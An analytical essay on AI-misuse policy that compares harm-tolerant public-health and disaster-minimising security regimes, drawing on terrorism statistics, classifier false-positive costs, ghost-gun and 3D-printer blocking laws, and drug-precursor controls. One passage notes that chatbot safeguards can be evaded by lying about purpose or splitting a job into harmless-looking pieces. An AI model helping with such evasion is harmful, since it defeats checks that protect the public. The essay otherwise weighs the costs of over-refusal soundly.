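A public-health agency would choose the policy that minimizes the sum of the harm it fails to prevent and the burdens it imposes, including the harmless uses it blocks. The agency would tighten a safeguard as long as each further step prevented more harm than it caused. Some harm would nearly always remain when it stopped, and the agency would tolerate that amount.

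A national-security agency would try to minimise the chance of even one disaster, and would treat cost mainly as a budget limit. But it can never reduce that chance to zero, so it also accepts some level of risk, even if nobody writes the figure down.

An example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Class A stands for diffuse harm and Class B for state-scale threats.

| Invented figures | Class A | Class B |
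|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths per success | 2 | 100,000 |
| Average deaths a year | 200 | 2,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a success | Practically zero | 82% |

Class B kills ten times as many people as Class A on average, but would cause no deaths in most decades. Over ten years there would be 200 attempts, each with a 99.9 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent. Anyone who set priorities from the last ten years of records would probably spend everything on Class A.

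Officials can judge Class A safeguards by counting successes. If a new safeguard halved the success rate, successes would fall from about 100 a year to about 50. The yearly count typically varies by only ten or so by chance, so officials would see the improvement within a year and could drop a safeguard that did nothing. In Class B, the same halving would raise the chance of a decade without a disaster from 82 percent to 90 percent, and officials could not tell a useful safeguard from a useless one by waiting. To rule out a rate of one disaster every fifty years at the usual 95 percent confidence, they would need about 150 years without a disaster. They would have to rely on tests of models, intelligence about attackers and expert judgement, and if those were badly wrong, they might not find out until a disaster happened.

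With these figures, Class B comes first under both ways of setting tolerance. Suppose instead that each success in Class B killed 5,000 people. Class B's average toll would drop to 100 deaths a year, half that of Class A. An agency minimising average harm would then put Class A first, while one minimising the chance of a disaster would still put Class B first.

One defence of the security agency is that deaths in a single large attack do more damage than the same number spread over a year. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, note that American share prices fell dramatically after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while share prices in London recovered the day after the 2005 bombings there. But a public-health agency could include such costs in its total and still minimise average harm. The better defence is that it may be impossible to estimate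 the average for Class B well enough to use it.

### How deadly attacks are distributed

Clauset and colleagues examined a database of terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, 9,101 of which killed at least one person. They found that the frequency of attacks falls with the number of deaths, x, according to a power law in which p(x) is proportional to x^(−α). For attacks that killed 12 or more people, they estimated the exponent α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06.

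The proportion of these attacks that kill at least x people is (x/12)^(−1.38). Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 24 times as rare, whether the starting point is 20 deaths or 200. Because this power law declines slowly, attacks far deadlier than average are a normal part of the pattern. Human heights, by contrast, follow a bell curve, and nobody is ten times the average height. Clauset and colleagues concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier.

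The physicist Mark Newman's review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that a power law has a finite mean only if its exponent α is above 2 and a finite variance only if α is above 3. At 2.38, the mean is (α − 1)/(α − 2) times the minimum of 12, or about 44 deaths per attack. The variance is infinite, so the average of past attacks stabilizes very slowly and one new event can shift it a long way. By Newman's formulas, the deadliest 1 percent of these attacks would cause about 28 percent of the deaths. A government that based its budget on a quiet decade would probably set aside too little.

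If α were 2 or lower, there would be no finite average to minimise. Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, counting injuries together with deaths. However, they had only 19 events, and the database overstated casualties from the largest, the Tokyo subway attack. The record for pandemics is longer. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed major outbreaks over about 2,500 years and found their death tolls "extremely fat-tailed", though they did not conclude that the risk is literally infinite. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that the data were compatible with a power law, but that thinner-tailed distributions could fit them equally well. None of this is much help in estimating how often someone might start a pandemic deliberately.

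Later work has also weakened the result for terrorism. The 2007 paper rejected the log-normal distribution, an alternative whose tail eventually thins out faster. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks and could no longer rule it out. They estimated that the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 between 1968 and 2007 was 11 to 35 percent, depending on the curve. For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a chance of 19 to 46 percent if attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. No attack of that size happened in those years, but every forecast was below 50 percent, so its absence does little to show which curve is right, much like a quiet decade in Class B.

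Other statisticians published criticisms alongside the paper. Mohler (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, doubted that one curve could describe attacks with different weapons. He refitted the explosives data with a separate tail for attacks that killed 80 or more, which cut the estimated chance of a September 11-sized bombing from 37 percent to about 4 percent. He conceded, however, that the 40 to 50 deadliest events may be too few to estimate a tail. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data. In two of their six set-ups, its 90 percent intervals contained the true probability only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

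White (2013) made a simpler point using assassinations of American presidents. Someone forecasting from the record in 1864 would have predicted none over the next forty years, but three presidents were killed by 1901. Someone forecasting in 1902 from the previous forty years would have predicted five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

The general pattern has held up better than the precise figures. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted power laws to 273 armed conflicts and 60 terrorist organisations and found exponents clustering around 2.5. Their power-law predictions for conflicts outside the sample were also more accurate than log-normal ones, though they were least accurate for the largest events, where data are sparse. *Discovering the mesoscale for chains of conflict* (2022) found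 that the log-normal fitted conflict data slightly better over the whole range, while the power law fitted better in the tail. In the latest study, *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) found exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5 but called their data "very crude approximations to a power law". With an exponent above 3, the variance would be finite and the largest events would matter less.

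These results raise a problem for splitting misuse policy by scale. If small and large attacks belong to one distribution, no death toll separates them, and preventing ordinary attacks also makes a catastrophe less likely. Clauset and Woodard's forecast fell to between 4 and 12 percent when they assumed 400 deadly attacks a year instead of 2,000. Spagat and colleagues found that in 50 of their 273 conflicts no event had killed more than 20 people, but they warn that such conflicts may still produce much larger events. A group's record of small attacks is therefore weak evidence that it should be handled as a public-health matter.

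Mohler's criticism supports the case for the split. It is hard to see how a knife attack could kill 10,000 people, so the death tolls of attacks with different weapons probably do not share one tail, and it is still reasonable to assign a weapon to a regime by its worst plausible toll. All these estimates also come from a world where attackers mostly used guns and bombs. Clauset and Woodard assumed that the process producing attacks stays the same over time, and they expected changes in technology to break that assumption eventually. AI could break it by increasing the number of attempts, the toll of each, or both.

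### What a false positive costs

The harm on the other side of the calculation comes largely from safeguards that stop legitimate users. In another invented example, an AI service handles a billion messages a day, and one in ten million, or 100 a day, comes from a real attacker. A classifier catches 95 percent of the attackers' messages and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones.

The classifier flags 95 of the attackers' messages and misses five. It also flags about a million harmless ones. Although it correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless messages, attackers are so rare that only about one flag in 10,500 is correct.

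Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the service only blocks the answer, one harmless message in a thousand gets a refusal, and the user rewords the question or looks elsewhere. If we value the annoyance of each wrongful refusal at one dollar, blocking is worthwhile when stopping one attacker's message prevents more than about $10,500 of harm on average. Blocking a question about a mass-casualty weapon seems to meet that threshold easily, but it is doubtful that blocking a scam email does, since the scammer can reword the request or try another model.

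If the service called the police instead, they would receive a million reports a day. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy about 21,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. A visit from the police also does an innocent person far more harm than a refusal. If each mistaken report cost $1,000 in officers' time and the innocent person's distress, a correct one would have to prevent more than $10 million of harm.

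A second check with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would cut the flags to about 90 correct and 1,000 false. About one flag in 12 would then be correct, and human reviewers could read those flags before any referral. But classifiers often make the same mistakes, so if one wrongly flags a crime novelist's questions, the next often will too. Developers can also change how readily a classifier blocks, as Anthropic did when it widened the safety margin for Claude Fable 5, but a classifier adjusted to catch more attackers also refuses more of everyone else.

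Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones. They express it as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

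The Targetedness Ratio describes how well an intervention separates the two:

(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

When the product is above one, the intervention removes more harm than value. In the invented example, misuses are one ten-millionth as common as uses, and the classifier is 950 times as likely to flag an attacker's message as it is to flag a harmless one. If a block affects misuses and uses equally, it is worthwhile only when the average misuse does over 10,500 times as much harm as the average use does good. Calling the police raises the average effect on innocent users, so the product falls. Accuracy matters just as much. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI tool for spotting AI-written text that had a true-positive rate of 26 percent and a false-positive rate of 9 percent. Its ratio is about three, compared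 with 950 for the invented classifier.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late, by limiting the harm or punishing the offender, because by then people know what the user did with the answer. In a shorter version of their paper, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they point out that banning all text about violence would stop a model from helping with fiction. They think restricting what a model can do, or who may use it, makes most sense when later measures are too weak, the possible harm is very large, and developers can aim the restriction narrowly. Governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading because defending against them is so hard. A fraudulent email is difficult to tell from a marketing email as it is being written, so Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly.

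Their formula is something of a rival to the two-regime proposal because it puts fraud and pandemics on one scale, with the right amount of restriction rising gradually with the stakes. A single agency could apply it to everything, but would need to know the average harm of a misuse. Banks and police forces can estimate that for fraud. For engineered pathogens, the estimate depends almost entirely on the largest event anyone thinks possible. The best argument for giving the security regime its own standard is that an agency without a reliable average can still try to keep the probability of a disaster below some limit.

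### The prevention paradox

People may dislike policies based on averages even where the averages are reliable. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985), by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, explained why. It separated the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. A high-risk strategy finds and protects the people most likely to fall ill, and a population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little.

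The population strategy often prevents more illness, because many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease because there are so many of them. But each person who changes a habit gains very little, even when the population benefits greatly. This is called the prevention paradox, and it may weaken public support for population-wide measures, as *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains.

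In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's population strategies and then complained that a friend had been fined for driving "just over 80" on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why the police did not go after boy-racers.

A population strategy for AI misuse would put mild safeguards on every conversation, while a high-risk strategy would find the likely attackers. Rose's distinction between cases and rates seems useful here. Marmot illustrates it with unclean water in *Economic and social determinants of disease*. Comparing families within a village might lead to advice about boiling water, while comparing villages might lead to a clean supply for everyone. Similarly, comparing chatbot users with one another might help identify dangerous people, while comparing one model's users with another's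 might show that a default setting is too permissive. Changing the default would not require judging anyone's intentions.

The paradox applies less easily to AI misuse, because it requires that the many people at low risk cause most of the harm. That might be true of impulsive offences, such as threats or fake sexual images of a classmate, which a small obstacle may deter. It is unlikely to be true of pathogens, where nearly all the danger comes from a few people with unusual skills and intentions. Refusing a chemistry student's request also mostly protects strangers, whereas a drinker who cuts down lowers their own risk, so AI refusals are more like speed limits than diets.

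*Combating Disease Mongering* reports that Rose also called the balance of benefit and risk in population measures "worrisome". They expose everyone to side effects for a small chance of benefit, including people who would never have fallen ill. For AI, the side effects are refusals and the monitoring of private conversations, and a public-health regime would have to count them as harms.

### Whether accepting some harm writes off victims

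Someone whose child died in an attack planned with a chatbot might reasonably object that an agency could have prevented the death but decided that doing so was too burdensome. On this view, tolerating any amount of harm means choosing in advance to let some people die.

A policy of zero tolerance would also harm people. To be certain that its chatbot never helped an attacker, a developer would have to withdraw it from everyone, including people who use it to recognise a poisoning or secure a hospital's computers. Some of them would come to harm as a result, and nobody would trace that harm to the policy. The security regime has the same problem, because a government that allows any research on dangerous pathogens accepts some chance of a disaster. Declining to put a number on that chance only makes it harder for the public to object.

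Setting a tolerance for harm is also different from permitting it. The agency that accepts 200 deaths a year in Class A is deciding how much to spend and restrict, but the killers still face trial, and the families are still owed whatever help the law provides. The agency has not chosen which 200 people will die. When everyone runs roughly the same small risk and benefits from the freedom that creates it, each person has some reason to accept the trade-off before knowing how it will turn out for them.

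That last argument fails when the risk falls mainly on one group. If most of the remaining harm fell on women whose former partners use AI to stalk them, officials would know roughly who was being harmed for everyone else's convenience. John thinks that resistance to Rose's conclusions reflects a real moral conflict between protecting the people at greatest risk and doing the most good overall, and that the arithmetic does not settle it. A public-health regime should therefore consider who suffers the remaining harm as well as how much there is, and sometimes spend more to prevent a death in a group that already faces most of the risk.

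The objection also succeeds against a tolerance that an agency sets once and never revisits. Accepting 200 deaths is defensible only while the next available safeguard would do more harm than good. If someone finds a cheap way to prevent 50 of them and the agency does nothing, it really is writing those people off. The objection also succeeds when the tolerance is chosen by whoever saves money from it. Under American law, credit-card holders can challenge unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell note that this gives banks a reason to invest in security. By contrast, a developer that loses customers when it refuses too much, but pays nothing when a stranger is defrauded, will tend to set its tolerance too high.

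## What firearms policy shows

The Class A figures were invented, but real figures exist for home-made guns. One fear about chatbots is that someone without a licence or much skill will follow digital instructions to make a weapon at home, and home-made guns are the closest precedent. Since 2013 American officials have tried to stop these guns with export controls, ordinary regulation of sellers and, most recently, laws that would require 3D printers to block gun designs. Researchers have measured the effects of more familiar gun laws, though for two decades the federal government funded very little of that work.

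### How home-made guns escaped the rules

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The Act works mainly through businesses. Companies that make or sell guns must hold federal licences, keep sales records, run background checks on private buyers and mark each gun with a serial number, which lets police trace a gun from a crime scene to its first buyer. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), most people in 1968 could not afford the equipment and materials to make a gun at home. Rules for businesses therefore covered nearly every new gun.

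The Act also treats the frame or receiver, which houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself. It does not specify how finished a frame must be to count. Some companies argued that a nearly finished frame, or a kit of parts, was not yet a firearm, and sold them without licences, background checks, records or serial numbers. The Court's main example was a kit that contained every component of a semi-automatic pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The kits appealed to hobbyists and to people who could not have passed a background check. Police call the assembled guns ghost guns because they can almost never trace them.

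In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that extended the Act to kits and unfinished frames that a buyer can "readily" complete. The agency judges this by how easy the job is and how much time, expertise and equipment it takes. Manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued before the agency could enforce the rule. They argued that the Act covers no kits, however complete, and a federal court in Texas and then the Fifth Circuit appeals court largely agreed.

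The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often call an unfinished object a "weapon" when its purpose is clear, as with a disassembled rifle, and that the Act covers starter guns, which need conversion before they can fire a bullet. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court needed only to find that it was lawful for some products. It left open whether other kits are too incomplete to count. To settle those cases, officials will have to ask how much work the seller has left to the buyer. AI companies ask a similar question when they assess their models' marginal uplift.

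The rule survived the change of administration, though perhaps not permanently. *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026), on the gun-trade site AmmoLand, reported in April that the plaintiffs' lawyers had learned that no replacement was coming. According to ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers*, last updated on 7 May 2026, however, the agency was still reviewing its more technically difficult rules and would propose changes if it found they were needed.

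### What the recovery figures can bear

Police recovered 1,629 suspected home-made guns in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023, according to the Justice Department. The seven-year total was 92,702, with links to nearly 1,700 homicides. Most of the political alarm comes from these figures, which count guns that police found and asked ATF to trace.

Trace counts are a poor measure of how many privately made guns exist. ATF concedes that the number is hard to know, since the guns carry no markings and their makers keep no records. Some of the rise in traces probably reflects police learning to recognise and report these guns. Not every traced gun is a crime gun, either. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, points out that the most common reasons for a trace are weapons offences and guns that were found or are under investigation, and that only about 10 percent of traces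 follow a violent crime. ATF also publishes the data late, and did not release its 2024 tables until the summer of 2026.

Weingarten (2025), a gun-rights writer, puts the same numbers in proportion in *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*. Home-made guns were 5.4 percent of all guns traced in 2023 and were associated with 1.5 percent of gun homicides from 2017 to 2023. The homicide share must be too low, because police never recover the gun in many killings, but it would have to be far higher for home-made guns to be a leading cause of American gun deaths, which numbered more than 44,000 in 2024. A public-health agency would want to know both that the problem grew about seventeenfold in six years and that it was still a small part of the total.

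Kriegstein (2026), in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*, reports that New York City police seized 10 ghost guns in 2020 and 293 in 2025. Between January and 10 August they seized 304 in 2024, 168 in 2025 and 199 in 2026, when ghost guns made up about 6 percent of all the guns they took. The department credits the fall since 2024 to enforcement, lawsuits against sellers and laws restricting shipments into the city. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one city, with no comparison group. The police also report that 3D-printed guns are still increasing, which may be because users move to another source when one is restricted (substitution).

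It is unclear how far printing has replaced kits nationally. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) notes that the federal total did not separate printed guns from the rest. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety reports that recoveries of printed guns rose by about 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, but increases that large usually start from a small base.

### Gun files as munitions

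The national-security approach to printed guns began in May 2013, after Defense Distributed, a company founded by a Texas law student named Cody Wilson, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then warned Wilson in a letter that they might be technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which require a licence to export military equipment or the information needed to make it. On this theory, posting a file online counts as exporting it because foreigners can download it. Wilson took the files down, but copies had already spread to file-sharing sites.

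The export rules still allowed Wilson to give the same files to any American in person, so the government was using a law about foreigners while much of the public worry was about criminals at home.

Wilson sued in 2015, arguing among other things that the government was restraining speech before publication. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined, by two votes to one, to suspend the restriction while the case went on. The majority reasoned that if the court allowed publication and the government later won, the files would stay online permanently, whereas a wrongful restriction would only delay the company. The dissenting judge thought this gave far too little weight to free speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

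The government then reversed its position. In a settlement made public in July 2018, it agreed to let the company publish and accepted that ordinary non-automatic guns up to .50 calibre are not inherently military. Washington and other states sued at once. On 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the change, though the company had posted files a few days earlier. In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the State Department had acted arbitrarily because it had not properly explained why files it had called a danger were now acceptable.

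The government tried again with new rules that, from March 2020, moved most non-military guns from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, which covers civilian goods with some military or security importance. The Commerce Department still required a licence in one case, for posting online a file that a machine can use directly to produce a frame or receiver. Lasnik blocked the move for gun files, but the Ninth Circuit lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government takes off the munitions list.

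After eight years, federal law still restricted posting ready-to-print frames online, though a different department now administered the restriction. Anyone who wanted the files could still get them. In 2020 a designer in Germany, whom American export rules did not cover, released plans for a semi-automatic weapon intended for people in countries with strict gun laws, and fighters in Myanmar later made it.

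The export controls appear to have achieved little against the diffuse harm. They kept one publisher from posting its design files for about five years. They may also have kept some casual users from finding the files on a well-known website while the designs were still crude, though nobody measured this. The growth in American ghost guns after 2017 came largely from kits traded domestically, which export law doesn't cover. The officials in charge had no reason to count shootings, because their job was to keep technical data from foreigners.

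The Fifth Circuit majority was right that a published file cannot be recalled, so the time to act is before publication. But acting early helps most when few people hold the information and one copy in the wrong hands could be disastrous, as with the design of a pandemic pathogen. The Liberator's files were already widely available, so one more copy added almost nothing to the danger.

States have since used ordinary civil and criminal law against the files. New Jersey prohibits distributing them, and Defense Distributed challenged that law as well. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the Third Circuit ruled this year that computer code can be protected speech, but because code is inherently functional, a challenger has to show that the particular code expresses ideas. A federal court in Florida applied the same reasoning in a case about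 California's restrictions and found too little evidence that the gun files expressed ideas. If other courts follow, governments will find it easier to regulate a file that directs a machine than an essay about guns, and a chatbot's answer lies somewhere between the two.

### Permits and locked cabinets

Public-health measures on guns apply to ordinary buyers and owners. Permit-to-purchase laws require a buyer to get a licence from the police or another authority before buying a handgun, usually in person and after a background check. Connecticut adopted one in 1995, along with a higher minimum age and a safety course. Researchers cannot assign laws to states at random, so in 2015 Kara Rudolph and colleagues compared Connecticut with a "synthetic" Connecticut, a weighted mixture of other states whose homicide rates had followed Connecticut's before the law. In the law's first ten years, Connecticut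 had about 40 percent fewer gun homicides than its synthetic counterpart. Homicides by other means did not fall in the same way, which is what one would expect if the law was responsible.

The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. The synthetic state was mostly Rhode Island, so a few unlucky years there could make Connecticut look successful. When Alexander McCourt and colleagues reworked the analysis in 2020 with data up to 2017, the estimated reduction in gun homicides shrank to about 28 percent. They also found that gun homicides in Missouri were about 47 percent higher than expected after the state repealed its permit law in 2007. The results from adopting a law and repealing one both suggest that permit laws reduce gun homicides, which is reassuring. But Missouri also loosened its self-defence law in 2007, and the later years include the unrest that followed the police shooting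 in Ferguson, so the repeal may not account for the whole increase.

Child-access prevention laws make an adult liable for leaving a gun where a child can get it. In 2004, Daniel Webster and colleagues compared youth suicides from 1976 to 2001 in states that passed such laws, before and after passage, with those in states that did not. They estimated that the laws lowered the suicide rate among 14- to 17-year-olds by about 8 percent, and the gun suicide rate by about 11 percent. In 2020, Hooman Azad and colleagues reported that gun deaths among children under 15 from 1991 to 2016 were about 13 percent lower under laws that punish negligent storage. They did not find a reduction under weaker laws that apply only when an adult recklessly provides the gun.

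The effects of child-access laws are much smaller than those claimed for permit laws, but the evidence for them is better. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, grades the evidence on gun policy in a continuing review called *The Science of Gun Policy*. The grades run from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive, which requires several sound studies that agree and draw on more than one data set. RAND gives this top grade to the evidence that child-access laws reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people, but not to the evidence for permit laws. This is partly because researchers can study many states that passed child-access laws at different times, while the best-known permit studies each rely on one or two states.

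### Twenty years with little money

RAND has rated the evidence on many other combinations of law and outcome as inconclusive, partly because Congress discouraged the research. In 1993 a CDC-funded study by Arthur Kellermann and colleagues found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress regarded this work as advocacy. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which forbade the CDC to use its injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also redirected $2.6 million of the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before, to other work.

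The sentence does not forbid research. But CDC officials could not tell what would count as advocacy, and they had seen what happened to the budget, so they almost stopped funding gun studies. Congress applied the same words to the National Institutes of Health in its 2012 budget. In 2018 it clarified that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence. Its 2020 budget provided $25 million for the research, split between the two agencies, which was the first dedicated money in more than twenty years.

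In 2017, David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated the shortfall in gun violence research by comparing funding and publications for each leading cause of death in the United States with the number of people it killed. Gun violence had received about 1.6 percent of the funding its death toll would predict, and researchers had published about 4.5 percent of the expected number of papers.

Basic data on guns also became harder to get. The CDC included a question about guns in the home in its large telephone health survey in every state in 2001, 2002 and 2004, then dropped the question. After that, researchers had to infer how many households in a state owned guns, often from the share of suicides that involved one. From 2003, Congress limited what ATF could release from its trace database outside law enforcement. So when officials and campaigners argued over ghost guns, they relied on a count that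 few outsiders could check.

Congress is only partly to blame for what researchers do not know about gun policy. Private foundations and some states kept paying for studies, and researchers could not have randomised gun laws even with more funding. But when the field lost its main funder, it also lost the people who would have trained in it, and the funding that returned in 2020 could not quickly replace them.

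### Printers that would refuse

The closest existing parallel to a rule that AI models must refuse to help with weapons is a law about 3D printers. New York and California both passed such laws this year, but neither law yet imposes a duty on printer manufacturers.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the budget. Under *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as published by Public.Law, a "firearms blueprint detection algorithm" would have to check every file before a 3D printer could start, and the printer would reject any file that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. The law also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. The state must first convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards, and officials then have nine months to turn these into regulations. If the experts decide that the technology is not feasible,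 no regulations follow until they find that it is. The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of seized guns, for companies to test their software against. ABC News reports that printers would not need the technology before 2029.

California's law went through several versions, and CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) preserves them. The June version would have banned the sale of printers without gun-detection software from December 2029, made manufacturers vouch for each model and made it a crime to disable the software to print guns. According to the Senate committee's analysis, the state would have had to set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives, and could not have required the software to catch every gun file.

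By the time the governor signed the bill on 26 September, legislators had removed nearly all of that. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the duty now depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes industry standards. From July 2027, the state will check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, officials have up to two years to issue their own requirements, which bind sellers a year later. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the state may stop checking. Requirements based on a standard published just before that deadline might not bind sellers until mid-2032. Existing machines are exempt (Morales, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026).

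Schmit and co-authors recommended something similar for AI, with an industry standard first and legal force later. California's version shows a weakness in that order. An industry body that is slow to agree, or never does, can postpone the law indefinitely without anyone having to vote against it.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) had the strictest wording. It called for blocking that even a user with significant technical skill could not defeat, and would have applied from July 2027. The bill died in March, according to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026). Later that month the governor signed a separate law, supported by Everytown, against printed ghost guns.

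Engineers and printer users object mainly that the blocking will not work. Weinberg (2026), who oversaw trust and safety at a large 3D-printing service, argues that software cannot tell what a part is for, because the switch for a gun's safety looks much like the switch for a door. Matching files against a list of known designs is easier, but a trivial change to a design can evade the match and leave the part working. Most printers also lack the computing power to analyse a shape, and many are never connected to the internet. Their control software is usually open source, so one modified update could remove the check. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) compares the blocking to copy protection, which tries and fails to stop general-purpose computers from doing particular things.

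Other objections concern people who have nothing to do with guns. The digital-rights group EFF expects false positives for film props and toys, and warns that printers would accept jobs only from the manufacturer's own software, which would tie owners to one company. It also expects trademark owners and governments to want the scanning for other uses once it exists. The trade publication All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* found little more than a 2024 press release behind one product that several bills cite.

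Supporters dispute the technical claims. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, says the technology already exists. An employee of Physna, an Ohio company that sells software for searching 3D shapes, told ABC News that such search is mature and ready for this use. A mandate would bring Physna business and inconvenience hobbyists, so both have an interest in the outcome. Neither side has published the figures that would settle the argument, which are the share of gun files a system catches and the share of harmless files it blocks on a realistic mix of print jobs.

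The better argument for the laws is that they could help without stopping experts. Everytown's examples from California include a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and police in Santa Rosa had earlier caught a 14-year-old making one. A modest obstacle might put off some people like these, much as a locked cabinet does. EFF's strong reply is that evasion takes skill only once. After somebody posts an altered file that passes the check, anyone who can print a gun today can print that one. So the value of blocking depends on how quickly altered files spread compared with how quickly companies update their software. Altered files would probably spread faster than updates reach printers that may never go online.

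### What carries over to AI

Many people regard the systems that stop ordinary paper printers from copying banknotes as a success. Weinberg argues that, to the extent these systems work, it is because a few companies make paper printers, keep the designs closed and resist modification, while 3D printers come from an open-source tradition in which owners expect to change everything. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like the paper printer, because the developer can check each request with plenty of computing power, update the check overnight and close an account. An open-weight model is more like the 3D printer, and Weinberg's objections apply to it almost unchanged.

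A chatbot's developer also has more context than a printer, which receives only a long list of movements. People asking a model for help often mention what the object is for. That should make false positives rarer, though people can lie about their purpose or split a job into harmless-looking pieces. New York's method of collecting known files would help less with a model, because there is no finite set of dangerous conversations to match against.

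The history of the Gun Control Act shows the risk of rules that depend on a small number of responsible businesses. The Act's rules worked for decades because making guns at home was difficult, and once it became easy, officials took until 2022 to adapt them. California's and New York's AI laws also depend on a small number of businesses, since they apply to the developers of the largest models. They will miss harms that someone can cause with a smaller or modified model.

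Even a printed gun usually needs some metal parts and always needs ammunition, which governments can regulate. They can also regulate the ingredients that makers of home-made explosives have to buy. In fraud, the AI model's output may be the whole weapon, so the AI developer, the bank and the phone company are among the few that can intervene.

The case for small obstacles applies partly to AI. The child-access studies are good evidence that making a weapon slightly harder to reach can prevent deaths among people who act on impulse or by accident, and a chatbot's refusal might do the same for a teenager in a crisis. But an effect of 8 or 13 percent may not transfer, because a teenager can open another chatbot after a refusal but may have no other gun if the cabinet is locked. The studies don't show whether small obstacles stop someone who has planned an attack for months.

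Developers could test this better than gun researchers can. States pass gun laws for their own reasons and at times that don't suit researchers, so the findings about Connecticut depend heavily on whether Rhode Island was a fair comparison. An AI company can introduce a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare how often users in each half persist, rephrase or give up. It could not easily learn what those people did afterwards, though, because police, hospitals and banks hold that information.

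This makes the funding restriction perhaps the most useful part of the precedent. Congress needed only one sentence and a small budget cut to deprive the field of funding, even though government agencies held the death certificates and police reports. Most of the records of AI misuse belong to the companies, which can decline to share them even if Congress does nothing. A public-health regime for AI would need a legal right to those records and a research budget that legislators could not easily take away, both in place before its findings angered anyone powerful.

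## What drug policy shows

Unlike gun researchers, American drug researchers never lost their main funder, and they have measured what happens when a government or company restricts something many people want. A chatbot's refusal is this kind of restriction. Someone who is refused may give up or find another supplier, and the value of the refusal depends on how many people do each.

### Cutting off an ingredient

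In the mid-1990s, American methamphetamine producers depended on a few chemical companies for ingredients that are also used in ordinary medicines. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the producers' ingredients nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 percent.

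Few drug operations have had a measured effect that large, but producers soon found new sources. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within eighteen months. If admissions rose at a steady rate over that period, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. A public-health agency would count that as a temporary success.

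Felony methamphetamine arrests fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of substantial reductions in property or violent crime. They studied a single event that affected the whole country, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Still, the market changed so suddenly that few explanations other than that event fit.

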